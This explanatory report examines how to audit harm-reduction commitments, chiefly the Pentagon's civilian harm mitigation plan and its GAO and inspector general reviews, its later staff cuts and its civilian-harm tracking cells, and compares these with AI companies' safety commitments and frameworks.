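# Auditing whether militaries and AI companies carry out their harm-reduction commitments

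## Harm-reduction commitments and what it means to check them

A harm-reduction commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will do, or not do, something specific to reduce harm. Armed forces make such commitments about the civilians their operations endanger and, more recently, about their own use of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build the most capable AI models make them about testing, security and the release of dangerous systems. Auditing a commitment means finding out whether the organisation kept it. The auditor first asks what the organisation promised, who has to act, by what date, and what a checker could see if they had acted.

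Some commitments answer all of that in a sentence. In August 2018 the US Congress gave the Pentagon 90 days to name a senior civilian official for its civilian casualty policy, so a checker need only see whether it named one by the deadline. Other commitments give a checker almost nothing to test. In July 2023 seven AI companies undertook to release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy) "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, noted that the companies gave no details of how they would decide. A theft or leak would break the promise, but a company could deliberately release weights, even recklessly, and still keep it.

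### The promises in order

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its recent commitments start with the 2018 law, whose text opens the department's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019). Congress wanted a policy that set common standards for recording strikes, investigating allegations and acknowledging harm across the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. It also wanted a public channel for anyone to submit an allegation. The Pentagon named its official on 23 October 2018, 71 days after the law's enactment. It produced a report on the policy on 1 February 2019, eight days before the 180-day deadline, but the policy was still in draft. Congress had set deadlines for the official and the report but not for the policy, which took effect on 21 December 2023, more than five years after the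 law.

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles set a standard of conduct but include no deadlines or ways to measure compliance. The Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons is more procedural, but its central requirement is still loosely defined. Senior officials must review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) points out that broad human input into where and how to use the weapon may be enough to meet this requirement.

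The easiest military promise to check is the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in August 2022 after a series of official studies and *New York Times* investigations into strikes that killed civilians. The plan presents protecting civilians as both a moral duty and a condition of lasting military success. Civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) is the Pentagon's name for work to prevent, assess, acknowledge and learn from harm to civilians. The plan has 11 objectives and 133 actions, and each action is assigned to a fiscal year. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, counted 26 actions for the first phase, which ended about five weeks after publication, then 73, 24 and 10 for the next three fiscal years, the last of which ended in September 2025. It found that the Pentagon had fully implemented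 none of the 11 objectives by then.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) is a standing instruction to the whole department. The plan had relied on having this policy in fiscal year 2022, and CIVIC (2024), the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-governmental organisation, found that the delay stalled every action that depended on it. The delay also left people waiting for a definition of civilian harm. The instruction defines it as civilian casualties (death or physical injury) and damage to or destruction of civilian objects that result from military operations. Other adverse effects, such as the loss of essential services, count only "to the extent practicable". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, considered this definition too narrow for the plan's own purpose. The definition also determines which events an auditor should expect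 to find in the log.

The companies' promises are more recent. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary White House commitments. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with cybersecurity and biology as priorities. They also promised to protect model weights and to publish more about what their models can and cannot do.

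Later in 2023 Anthropic and then OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, which are company policies that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That gave outsiders a date and a condition to check, though each company chose its own thresholds. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

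### What a checker can observe

An indicator is an observable fact that helps a checker judge a commitment. Four kinds matter here: resources, activities, records and harm.

Resources are usually the first sign that an institution is acting on a commitment. For fiscal year 2023, the Pentagon received $41.75 million for the CHMR Action Plan, according to *Civilian Harm* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Of that, $27.2 million was for staff at existing headquarters and $7.8 million was for a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a hub for expertise, training and analysis, which US law also requires. Funding shows that somebody took the commitment seriously enough to pay for it, but it doesn't guarantee that posts are filled. In August 2023, the centre had hired seven of the 30 staff it wanted by the end of September.

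Activities are the meetings, courses and tests. The committee overseeing the plan intended to meet every quarter and met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024. In August 2023, the Army held its first class for staff who would challenge a commander's assumptions to help prevent mistaken targeting. An AI company's equivalent is a red-team exercise on a new model. Any of these activities can take place without changing a decision. Ee and O'Brien found this gap in the White House commitments, where the companies promised to red-team but never explained how the results would affect a release.

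Audits rely heavily on records because they are dated and a checker can compare them. Under the 2023 instruction, combatant commands must publish the status and results of their civilian harm reviews at least quarterly, with a tracking number for each incident. A commander may leave out an incident to protect secrets or a pending investigation, or to avoid spreading suspected disinformation. AI companies publish a system card or model card with a new model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. In both cases, the organisation being audited writes the record and knows who will read it.

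Civilian casualty totals measure the harm these commitments are meant to reduce, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone carried out a plan, because they also change with the amount of fighting and how hard the military looks for casualties. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) gives a 2025 toll of 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in Yemen. Fifteen other reported incidents in Yemen were still under assessment.

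### Implementation and effect

An audit can check implementation, which is whether the organisation took the promised action, and effect, which is how the action changed the amount of harm. The Pentagon and GAO disagreed about this distinction. GAO's auditors asked officials across the department what would count as improvement under the plan, and many did not know. Central Command officials could not describe the plan's end state. A Navy official said lower-level staff were asking what the plan was meant to fix. An official in the policy office that ran the plan told the auditors that the only measure under discussion was the start date of each action.

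GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effect. The Pentagon refused, arguing that progress through the list of actions was an appropriate measure of improvement and that goals based on observed harm were infeasible because there had been so few recent cases.

The Pentagon had a point about the numbers, because the scale of operations varies too much for a yearly death count to show the effect of a training course. Africa Command carried out roughly 225 strikes in Somalia between 2017 and April 2023, compared with about 5,000 strikes in the first 12 days of the 1991 Gulf War. But counting completed actions doesn't measure effect either, because an action can be completed without reducing harm. GAO's answer was not entirely satisfying. It said it was not asking for casualty targets, and one of the measures it suggested, the percentage of unit commanders trained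 by a certain date, still measures activity. Estimating effect would require comparing harm per strike in similar operations, for example before and after a change or between commands that adopted it early and late, with the same definition and the same effort at counting throughout.

### An invented example

Suppose a military command promises to assess every allegation of civilian harm within 90 days. (The real instruction sets no number of days, only "as soon as practicable".) By the end of the year, the command has logged 40 allegations and assessed 30, 12 of them within 90 days.

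The command broke its promise, because it completed 18 assessments late, but its on-time rate depends on the ten allegations it has not assessed. If all ten are more than 90 days old, the command met its deadline in 12 of 40 cases, or 30%. If all ten arrived in the last few weeks of the year, they are not yet due, and the rate is 12 of 30, or 40%. The command could also truthfully say that it assessed 30 of 40 allegations, or 75%, but that figure ignores the deadline. To calculate the on-time rate, the auditor needs the date each allegation arrived and the date someone closed it.

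Each count also has its own limit. The 40 are the allegations that the command logged, not the incidents that happened, so a command that took down its reporting website would log fewer allegations and probably score better. The 30 show that staff closed files, but not that they interviewed anyone or reached the right answer. Under the real instruction, a unit can recommend stopping at an initial review if it finds no US operation that matches the report, so the auditor would have to ask whether the 30 include such cases. The 12 measure speed, which depends on when the command starts counting its 90 days. Real assessment staff may have to go back to a source for the time and place of an incident, and a command could start counting at the first message or only once it had those details.

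None of the figures gives the number of civilians killed or shows whether the assessments changed how the command plans its strikes. If the following year's log lists 20 allegations, all assessed on time, implementation will be perfect. But the log won't show whether harm halved, there were fewer strikes, or the strikes moved to a region where survivors have no internet connection.

### Who can check

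An organisation that assesses itself has the most access but also the clearest conflict of interest. Examples of self-assessment include the Pentagon's yearly civilian casualty report to Congress, known as the Section 1057 report after the law that requires it, and an AI company's system card.

Official inspectors have nearly as much access. GAO's auditors read classified versions of the studies behind the plan and interviewed 11 officials at Special Operations Command alone. The Pentagon then complained that those officials did not speak for the command, and GAO replied that the Pentagon had identified them as its experts. Inspectors can only recommend changes. Their independence can also come into question. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported such concerns about the Pentagon's inspector general after one was suddenly dismissed and a successor with earlier ties to the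 Trump administration was appointed.

AI companies face no standing inspector with comparable reach. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessment of these companies relies on public information and public products. Readers of published material cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies that let reviewers in do so by private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the reviewers publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the insides of models, and to interview staff. Outside groups that study the military also work without internal files, but they can talk to survivors and visit bomb sites, and AI reviewers mostly lack an equivalent source.

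A court can compel documents and testimony, but only if somebody has a legal right to bring the case. The 2023 instruction states that it creates no right that any party can enforce against the United States. The companies' voluntary promises generally created no enforceable right either, though SB 53 changes this for safety frameworks in California.

### How far the comparison holds

Militaries and AI companies are difficult to audit for the same reason. Each writes its own promises and holds most of the evidence about whether it keeps them. Both tend to promise procedures because outcomes are hard to guarantee. Their commitments have also begun to conflict. In early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon refused and, according to the Brennan Center, designated the company a "supply chain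 risk", a designation Anthropic is contesting. A company's promise about how customers will use its model gives little assurance if the customer will not agree to it, and even less if the use is secret.

Militaries protect secrets by classifying them, and inspectors with clearance can still see them. AI companies withhold information to protect trade secrets and security, and they largely choose which outsiders see it. A defence secretary can order named offices to carry out 133 actions, and a later secretary can let the work lapse across the whole department at once. No one has that authority over the AI industry. The seven companies that made commitments in 2023 disagreed about something as basic as whether to give model weights away, and their joint text left the matter open. They also compete for customers, so a company that holds back a model to finish its tests may lose business to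 a rival that does not. Generals fear falling behind foreign armies, but a command that takes an extra week over a casualty assessment does not lose customers to a competitor.

Audits of militaries and AI companies differ most in whether there are victims whose cases can be investigated. A strike has a date and a place, and victims' relatives often keep asking about it. In 2018 a US air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child by the military's own admission. Civil society groups kept sending information, and in 2025 Africa Command reopened the case and acknowledged a third death, a teenage boy. Many of the dangers in an AI company's safety framework, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, have produced no comparable incident to investigate. The lack of an incident doesn't show that the safeguards work, because they may be worthless and nobody may have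 tried to get past them yet. An auditor of an AI company therefore has to rely much more on resources, activities and records.

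## Official reviews and inspections of the Pentagon's civilian harm plan

The Pentagon's offices and researchers it sponsored spent nearly a decade studying how US forces harm civilians before the Pentagon wrote the CHMR Action Plan. Two official inspections of the plan followed. GAO examined the first year of work and published its findings in March 2024. The Pentagon's inspector general then checked progress on all 133 actions between October 2024 and September 2025, a period in which most of the work stopped.

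### The reviews behind the plan

Pentagon officials gave GAO a list of nine studies that had shaped the plan. In the earliest, from 2013, analysts on the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US military officer, looked at civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The main cause was misidentification, in which troops attack civilians they believe to be the enemy. The military had worked hard on collateral damage, in which an attack on real enemy forces also hits people nearby, but had paid less attention to misidentification.

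The Joint Staff completed another review of civilian casualties in April 2018. Its findings are largely classified, but GAO could describe two of the recommendations. The reviewers wanted the Pentagon to invest in tools that help ground commanders understand what is happening around them, and to estimate civilian casualties as a range.

In May 2021 the inspector general reported on Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. According to a later summary by the inspector general's office (DoD OIG, 2026), the command and its subordinates had followed the rules for choosing and striking targets but were inconsistent in documenting reported casualties, and their casualty reviews might contain errors and omissions. Without complete files, Central Command could neither show that its subordinates had followed policy nor draw proper lessons from past incidents. The inspector general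 asked commanders in Afghanistan and in the campaign against Islamic State to recheck every casualty report since November 2019 that had led to an assessment or investigation. In November 2021 the office also found that Central Command's and Special Operations Command's rules for reporting violations of the law of war did not match Pentagon policy.

The defence secretary ordered reviews of two strikes. The Air Force's inspector general examined the drone strike of 29 August 2021 in Kabul, which killed ten civilians after US forces mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State attacker. That review is classified. US Army Forces Command examined a strike of 18 March 2019 at Baghuz, Syria. Its findings are also classified, but a public summary includes recommendations to improve commanders' situational awareness through better procedures and command systems.

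RAND, a research organisation, wrote two of the nine studies. The first, from January 2022, covered the Pentagon's casualty policies as a whole. It found that commands planning for a major war against a well-armed opponent were unprepared to deal with civilian harm. It also compared how the military and outside groups count casualties. The military tends to give one figure, based mostly on its own operational records and intelligence, while outside groups give ranges and draw on local news, social media and video. The results are sometimes very different. The second study, from March 2022, covered the battle for Raqqa in Syria. The US-led coalition had relied on air power to protect its own troops, so it knew less about the civilians inside the city and found it harder to tell them from fighters.

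The reviews repeatedly found the same weaknesses. The 2018 review and those of Baghuz and Raqqa found that commanders knew too little about the people near a target. In Afghanistan, troops had misidentified civilians for years before the Kabul strike. The main problem in the inspector general's 2021 report was record-keeping, and the Pentagon had no department-wide database of civilian harm. The plan made fixing each of these problems an objective, so readers can trace them through the later inspections.

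### GAO's comparison of the plan with the studies

GAO's auditors looked in the plan for 68 recommendations from the nine studies and found 61, or 90%. One auditor made the comparison, a second reviewed it, and they discussed any disagreements. The test was lenient because a recommendation counted as captured if any part of it appeared in the plan. The comparison also covers only what the Pentagon wrote in August 2022, before it had done most of the work.

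Five of the seven missing recommendations concerned a single operation or component, and the Pentagon reasonably left them out of a department-wide plan. Special Operations Command carried out one of them anyway. Another missing recommendation, from RAND's Raqqa study, was to put more effort into publicising enemy tactics that break the law of war. A Pentagon official said the plan covered this broadly, but GAO could not find it in the plan.

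The seventh was the advice, given by the Joint Staff in 2018 and RAND in 2022, to estimate casualties as a range. Officials in the Pentagon's policy office told GAO they did not oppose ranges. A Joint Staff official opposed them, saying that a single figure the military can confirm is more accurate than an unconfirmed range, and that the Pentagon did not want to answer for a range that proved wrong. But a confirmed figure is a minimum because it leaves out deaths that the military could neither confirm nor rule out, and RAND's comparison suggests there can be many of them.

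GAO mainly criticized the plan for having no measures of its effect on civilian harm. Its auditors thought a quiet period, before operations picked up again, was a good time to choose measures, but the Pentagon refused to set any. As a result, the inspector general's evaluators could later check only whether people had carried out the plan's actions.

The auditors also found confusion about where the plan applied. The policy office said it covered cyber and space operations, since interfering with a navigation satellite, for example, could send civilians the wrong way. Northern Command officials doubted that it applied to them. At Indo-Pacific Command, which prepares for a possible war with China, one official asked how anyone could guard against mistaken identification in each of hundreds or thousands of strikes. In 2022, RAND had reported the same lack of preparation for large wars. The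 Pentagon replied that the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre, was studying the plan's use across all kinds of warfare. GAO asked for documents about the study but received none.

The Pentagon complained that GAO had judged the plan too early and that the gaps were minor and to be expected in the first months. GAO softened its report's title but kept its findings. In October 2023, the department's own officials had told the auditors that the schedule for six of the 11 objectives was aggressive and that the work might not be finished by September 2025.

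### How the inspector general rated progress

The inspector general's evaluators first required the plan's steering committee, the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, other Pentagon offices and the intelligence agencies to answer questions about their progress and provide supporting documents. The evaluators read summaries of the committee's meetings and visited the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and the Joint Special Operations Command. They also met nine outside groups, including CIVIC and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties.

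They then rated each component, meaning each command, department or office that had to carry out an action. There were five ratings:

| Rating | What it meant for a component |
|---|---|
| Complete | It had finished the action, and the result met the plan's intent |
| Waived | The steering committee had excused it from the action |
| On track | Its progress met the intent and should finish on the plan's schedule |
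| On track but delayed | It had missed the scheduled date but would finish by the end of September 2025 |
| At risk | Its work might not meet the intent, it had no plan to finish by September 2025, or the evaluators lacked the evidence to judge |

Treating missing evidence as a risk was sensible, because an office could not protect its rating by withholding documents.

The evaluators combined the component ratings into a department-wide rating for each action. They rated an action complete only if every assigned component had completed it. It was mostly complete if more than 50% of the components, but not all, were complete, on track, or on track but delayed. It was partially complete if 10% to 50% were, and at risk if fewer than 10% were. Regardless of that percentage, the evaluators also rated an action at risk if the work done might not have met the plan's intent.

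Objectives were rated in much the same way, with actions in place of components. An objective was mostly complete if more than half of its actions, but not all, were complete or mostly complete. It was at risk if fewer than 10% were, or if its intent would not be achieved.

"Mostly complete" is therefore a generous label. An action could be rated mostly complete before any component had finished, as long as enough of them were expected to finish on time. Objective 11, which has 12 actions, could get the same rating with seven such actions and nothing finished. "Complete" is very strict by comparison, because one late command could keep an action, and therefore a whole objective, from being rated complete. The definitions also leave a small gap. An action with every component on track but none finished fit neither label, because "mostly complete" excludes cases where all the components count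 toward it. The evaluators presumably used common sense in such cases.

### One action and ten commands

Suppose an action requires each of ten combatant commands to issue its own policy on civilian harm. By February 2025, five of the ten commands the inspector general assessed had in fact drafted one. The office published no ratings for individual commands, so the ratings below are invented. In this example, five commands stop work between February and July.

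| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 |
| On track | 3 | 0 |
| On track but delayed | 2 | 0 |
| Waived | 1 | 1 |
| At risk | 3 | 8 |
| Share that counts as progress | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Rating for the whole action | Mostly complete | Partially complete |

The published method has no rule for counting a waived command. Excluding it from the total gives 67% in February and 11% in July, and neither rating changes.

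In July, eight of the ten commands are at risk, but the action as a whole still qualifies as "partially complete" because one command has finished and the threshold is 10%. That one command keeps the action out of the lowest category even if the other nine give up, unless the evaluators decide that the work may not have met the plan's intent.

### The ratings of February and July 2025

In February 2025 the Pentagon seemed to be doing fairly well. The evaluators thought that ten of the 133 actions might miss the September deadline and that the work on four might not meet the plan's intent. In the body of its report, DoD OIG counted seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete. Its appendix, which goes through the objectives one by one, has six and five. The office did not explain the difference, and since the body does not name the objectives in each group, there is no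 way to tell which one moved. (The number of components that reported trouble hiring staff also changes, from 15 on one page to 14 on another.) The appendix is the better guide because it gives reasons:

| Objective | February 2025 rating | What was missing or later lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steering committee | Partially complete | No meetings after December 2024 |
| 2. Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Mostly complete | Staff and leaders left |
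| 3. Doctrine, training and exercises | Partially complete | Military departments had not finished their updates |
| 4. Knowledge of civilians in targeting | Mostly complete | Commands' intelligence products did not include it |
| 5. Misidentification and bias | Partially complete | No defined level of certainty for identifying a target |
| 6. Reporting and data platform | Mostly complete | The Army suspended the platform |
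| 7. Assessments and investigations | Mostly complete | Few commands had practised using their assessment cells |
| 8. Responding to harm | Partially complete | Key guidance was out of date |
| 9. Work with allies' forces | Mostly complete | Commands still had to finish assessing their allies |
| 10. Multinational operations | Partially complete | The Army and Air Force had not added the subject to exercises |
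| 11. Dedicated posts | Mostly complete | Commands reassigned staff, and the 2026 budget proposal removed most of the funding |

In July 2025 the evaluators revised all 11 ratings to "at risk". They explained that one or more components assigned to the actions had stopped work. Under the rating thresholds, that is not enough to justify the change. One inactive component could itself be at risk, but an action became at risk only when fewer than 10% of its components were making progress, and an objective only when fewer than 10% of its actions were at least mostly complete. Some objectives had included a good deal of finished work. For example, the Joint Staff had updated eight of its doctrine publications between June and September 2024, and those updates remained after people stopped working on the plan.

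The evaluators may have relied on the other test, under which an objective is at risk if its intent will not be achieved. That would be a fair judgement about the steering committee. The Joint Staff argued that the committee objective was finished because the committee itself had declared all four of its actions complete by December 2024. But the committee's purpose was continuing oversight by senior officials, which it cannot provide if it never meets. However, the evaluators did not say that they were applying this test across all 11 objectives, and they did not publish the component or action ratings needed to repeat the calculation. The July ratings make most sense as a forecast that the Pentagon would miss its deadline. The Pentagon did miss it, with no objective fully implemented by the end of September.

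One unfinished action was enough to keep an objective from being complete, so that result does not mean that all 133 actions failed. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) referred to 133 incomplete actions, which is more than the inspector general found. Some objectives would probably have missed the deadline even without cuts. The evaluators reported that the Pentagon was never going to finish creating career tracks for civilian harm specialists by September 2025. The policy office did not produce a framework for assessing allies' practices until October 2024, although staff elsewhere were supposed to carry out the first assessments in fiscal year 2023. Slow hiring caused much of the delay. Even a fully staffed Pentagon would have been unlikely to finish every action needed to complete all 11 objectives.

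The ratings also depended on how the evaluators read the plan's wording. One action required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across its doctrine. It did so, but the evaluators decided that the result might not meet the plan's intent, because doctrine is only advice and nobody had set the level of certainty a commander needs before identifying someone as a target. The Joint Staff answered that the action required only consistent terms in doctrine. Its reading fits the wording better, but the plan included the objective because troops kept mistaking civilians for the enemy, and shared terms without a required standard leave much of that problem in place.

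### The tracking tool and the refused requests

The steering committee tracked progress with a tool on Advana, a Pentagon data system. Components entered their own updates, which dashboards displayed. An official in the policy office told the evaluators that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The inspector general concluded that the committee should have had a way to verify that a component had finished an action.

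The Joint Staff disputed this, saying that it had checked the commands' entries, that a one-star officer had to be involved in each response, and that many actions required documents as proof. It also denied that anyone had used a tool by the name the inspector general gave, but confirmed that the Pentagon tracked the plan on Advana. The evaluators could have settled the dispute by looking at the system, but officials in the policy office refused to give them access. The officials said that components had entered their progress incorrectly and that reviewing the data would not help.

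If the entries were as bad as the officials said, the evaluators needed to see them. They could have compared each command's claims with the documents it had sent to see whether commands were exaggerating or just filling in the forms badly. The policy office was the committee's secretariat, so in refusing access it was also withholding evidence about its own work. It also turned down a request to observe a committee meeting and did not provide the committee's rules of business.

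The evaluators could still base serious criticism on the components' documents and the summaries of past meetings. The committee did not name the office responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into a roughly three-year plan. Even then, some entries listed only "combatant commands", which was as vague as the plan itself. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete this finding and several others. The inspector general kept them, noting that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

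### Work that stopped before any decision

In February 2025 the acting head of the policy office and the civilian head of the Army each sent proposals to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to close the centre or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to cancel the plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, and in June it proposed a budget that would cut CHMR funding and posts. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals.

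The work stopped anyway, so the proposal had much the same effect as an order. DoD OIG found that the Army had halted all its CHMR activities, including payments for the data platform and for instructors who taught staff to challenge targeting assumptions. One command had largely given up its CHMR staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another said the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change significantly, which was a reasonable choice for a command with other demands on its budget.

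Some people involved describe more direct instructions. The Daily Herald reported that officials had received a first-day order to plan the centre's closure, and that its leaders later heard the Pentagon was going ahead with plans to halt all civilian harm work. Wes Bryant, who had led the centre's harm assessments, told The Intercept (2025) that April that there was an "overt and ongoing effort" to shut it. He later called the inspector general's report a whitewash for leaving this out. Bryant lost his job in the cuts and has reason to be angry, but he was also in a position to know. The inspector general's narrower claim, that Hegseth had not formally announced a decision, could be true even if people had received private instructions.

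Senior commanders had asked Hegseth to keep the programme. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One, reports that he polled them in early 2025 on three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or abolishing the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, while the heads of two commands rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. The nine accepted a large cut when the alternatives were worse, so the article's description of every commander rebuffing the idea of cuts is accurate only for the other two.

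The actual cuts went further. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine at the end of the year, seven civilians and two military personnel, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials said there were still nine in July 2026. The centre had been due to become fully operational by the end of 2025. Before the cuts, it had given basic training to 212 people from the commands, intelligence agencies and other departments. The remaining staff were developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

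Estimates for the whole department vary more. Defense One's sources described a fall from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) put the starting figure at more than 150, and CIVIC counted over 160 at the end of 2024. The sources may have counted contractors and people with other duties differently. Defense One reported that Central Command's civilian harm staff fell from 16 to one before the war with Iran began in February 2026, although the command had said it needed at least nine to function. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by a CIVIC staff member for Just Security, reports a drop from about ten to one. All these accounts agree that the program lost most of its staff. The inspector general's report gives no headcount, which is surprising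 because one of the plan's 11 objectives was to create dedicated posts.

The data platform was meant to solve the record-keeping problem that the inspector general had described in 2021 by storing reports, assessments, investigations and condolence payments in one standard form for the whole department. By early 2025 the Army had finished three of five planned test versions. The inspector general's report describes the platform as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but its appendix says that users who tested the platform found it unusable, with serious problems in its data management and interfaces. More work might have fixed those problems, but the Army stopped paying for it, so the Pentagon still had no department-wide database, as in 2022.

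### Whether the Pentagon is complying with the law

The Pentagon could abandon the plan because it is not a law. But two provisions of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, limit how much of the work the Pentagon could drop along with the plan.

The first provision, a note to 10 U.S.C. 134, contains the 2018 requirement for a policy on civilian casualties and a senior civilian official to "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" it. The Pentagon wrote its 2023 instruction to meet this requirement. The second provision, 10 U.S.C. 184, comes from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. It requires the defence secretary to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and lists nine purposes for it.

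The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, because it no longer had many of the people and tools needed to carry it out. The data platform alone was meant to support three of the centre's nine purposes. The office recommended that the Pentagon write a plan to comply with both provisions, covering the staff and tools required and the risks of not having them.

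Elbridge Colby, the head of the policy office, replied in December 2025 that no such plan was necessary. He argued that the Pentagon had met the 2018 requirement by naming the senior official, and that it was complying with the provision on the centre because the centre still had dedicated full-time staff. He promised reviews of the centre by the end of January 2026 and of the policy by the end of the year, so that both would reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction".

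The inspector general rejected both arguments. Naming an official was only part of a duty that also included overseeing compliance, and Congress had given the centre specific tasks, which it could not fulfil just by employing a handful of staff. The text of the law supports the inspector general. Under Colby's reading, the Pentagon could comply by appointing an official who did nothing and employing a few people at the centre with no work.

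The inspector general did not prove that the Pentagon had broken the law. The evaluators set out to check the action plan, and they inferred the legal problem from the plan's failure because the 2023 instruction was to take effect through the plan's phases. They did not test whether each command was following the instruction. Just Security's article says the inspector general found violations, which is stronger than the inspector general's "may not comply". The article also sensibly suggests that Congress order a separate report on the instruction itself. That report could check whether commands had assessed the allegations they received and published the results on time, which would give a much clearer answer about compliance.

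The inspector general marked both of its recommendations as unresolved. One was a modest request for the Joint Staff to give commands sample policies and training materials, so that each command did not have to write its own. The Joint Staff said it already shared such material. It also asked the inspector general to remove the word "expedite", arguing that its five-stage process for drawing lessons could not go faster without losing quality. Only Hegseth or Congress can make the Pentagon act on either recommendation.

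### What has happened since

When the inspector general published the report in May 2026, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's secretary at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." In July, ProPublica reported, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth to ask why officials had refused the evaluators' requests (Crow and Warren, 2026). They pointed out that Hegseth and Colby had both promised before their confirmation to cooperate with the inspector general. They also asked for staff numbers by office for January 2025 and the present, which would fill the gap in the inspector general's report. The review of the centre, which Colby had promised for January, was still outstanding.

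Congress has kept the legal requirements in place and restored a little of the money. For fiscal year 2026, it provided $11.6 million under the label "conflict operations analysis", although the Pentagon had requested cuts. That is about 16% of the $72.8 million the Pentagon had earlier estimated the plan would need, though it is unclear whether that estimate was a yearly cost or a total.

Lawmakers and CIVIC have asked whether the Pentagon spent any of the money on civilian harm work. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 appears to contain no dedicated funding for this work.

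The Pentagon has also considered a partial reversal. In April 2026, four months after telling the inspector general that no compliance plan was necessary, Colby proposed to Hegseth that the department rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff. Regional commands would get civilian harm staff back, and the centre would move from the Army, which had wanted to close it, to the Joint Staff. Defense One reported that the commanders supported the proposal. Seventy posts would be about 35% of the earlier workforce, the same share that would have remained under the 65% cut that nine commanders chose in early 2025.

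Colby's memo justified that number by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay people whom US forces had harmed, all of which happens after a strike. The reviews from 2013 to 2022 had found just as much wrong with what commanders knew before a strike, and it is unclear how many of the 70 would work on that problem.

Hegseth had not approved the proposal by 31 August 2026, according to Fadel and Bowman. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that a multinational group on civilian protection that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters in September without an American delegation.

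## Civilian-harm tracking cells and casualty counts

The investigations and reports to Congress that Colby wanted to staff depend on civilian-harm tracking cells, small military teams that receive, record and assess reports of civilian harm. The cells' findings supply the figures in the Section 1057 report. Outside groups count casualties from many of the same strikes, so their counts can be compared with the military's.

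### From the NATO cell to today's cells

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, set up its Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008. ISAF's commanders had military as well as moral reasons for wanting the cell. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) cites a finding by Condra and colleagues (2010) that an average-sized district had one additional insurgent attack in the six weeks after each ISAF incident with two civilian casualties.

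The cell tracked only harm from ISAF's own operations, while the United Nations mission in Afghanistan recorded casualties from all sides. Lecolle, Sathyanarayanan and Volle-Marvaldi, in a case study published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treat tracking and recording as distinct approaches. The military has the strike video and flight logs, but outside recorders are more likely to have the names of the dead.

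In 2011 ISAF expanded the cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team with more staff and more contact with civil society. According to Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan*, the team's data influenced pre-deployment training and recommendations for tactical directives, a commander's orders on when and how troops may use force. Casualties caused by special forces and clandestine agencies were harder to account for.

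Under current Pentagon policy, each combatant command must have one of these staffs, called a civilian harm assessment cell, before and during a conflict. The Department of War's report for 2025 sets out the cells' procedure. A report of harm can come from a pilot, a journalist, a relative, a non-governmental organisation or a social media post. The staff need to know when and where the incident happened, whether anyone may have been hurt or anything damaged, and whether US forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, they should go back to the source for it where practicable.

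The staff then try to match the report to a US operation by searching the military's records within a window of time and distance around the reported incident. The Pentagon dates one 2024 air strike in Iraq to the night of 2–3 February, for example, so a search limited to a single date might miss it. Matching depends on complete strike records, which Central Command has not always kept. In 2024 Africa Command closed five reports without finding US forces responsible, four of them because it could not match the report to any US strike or other attack.

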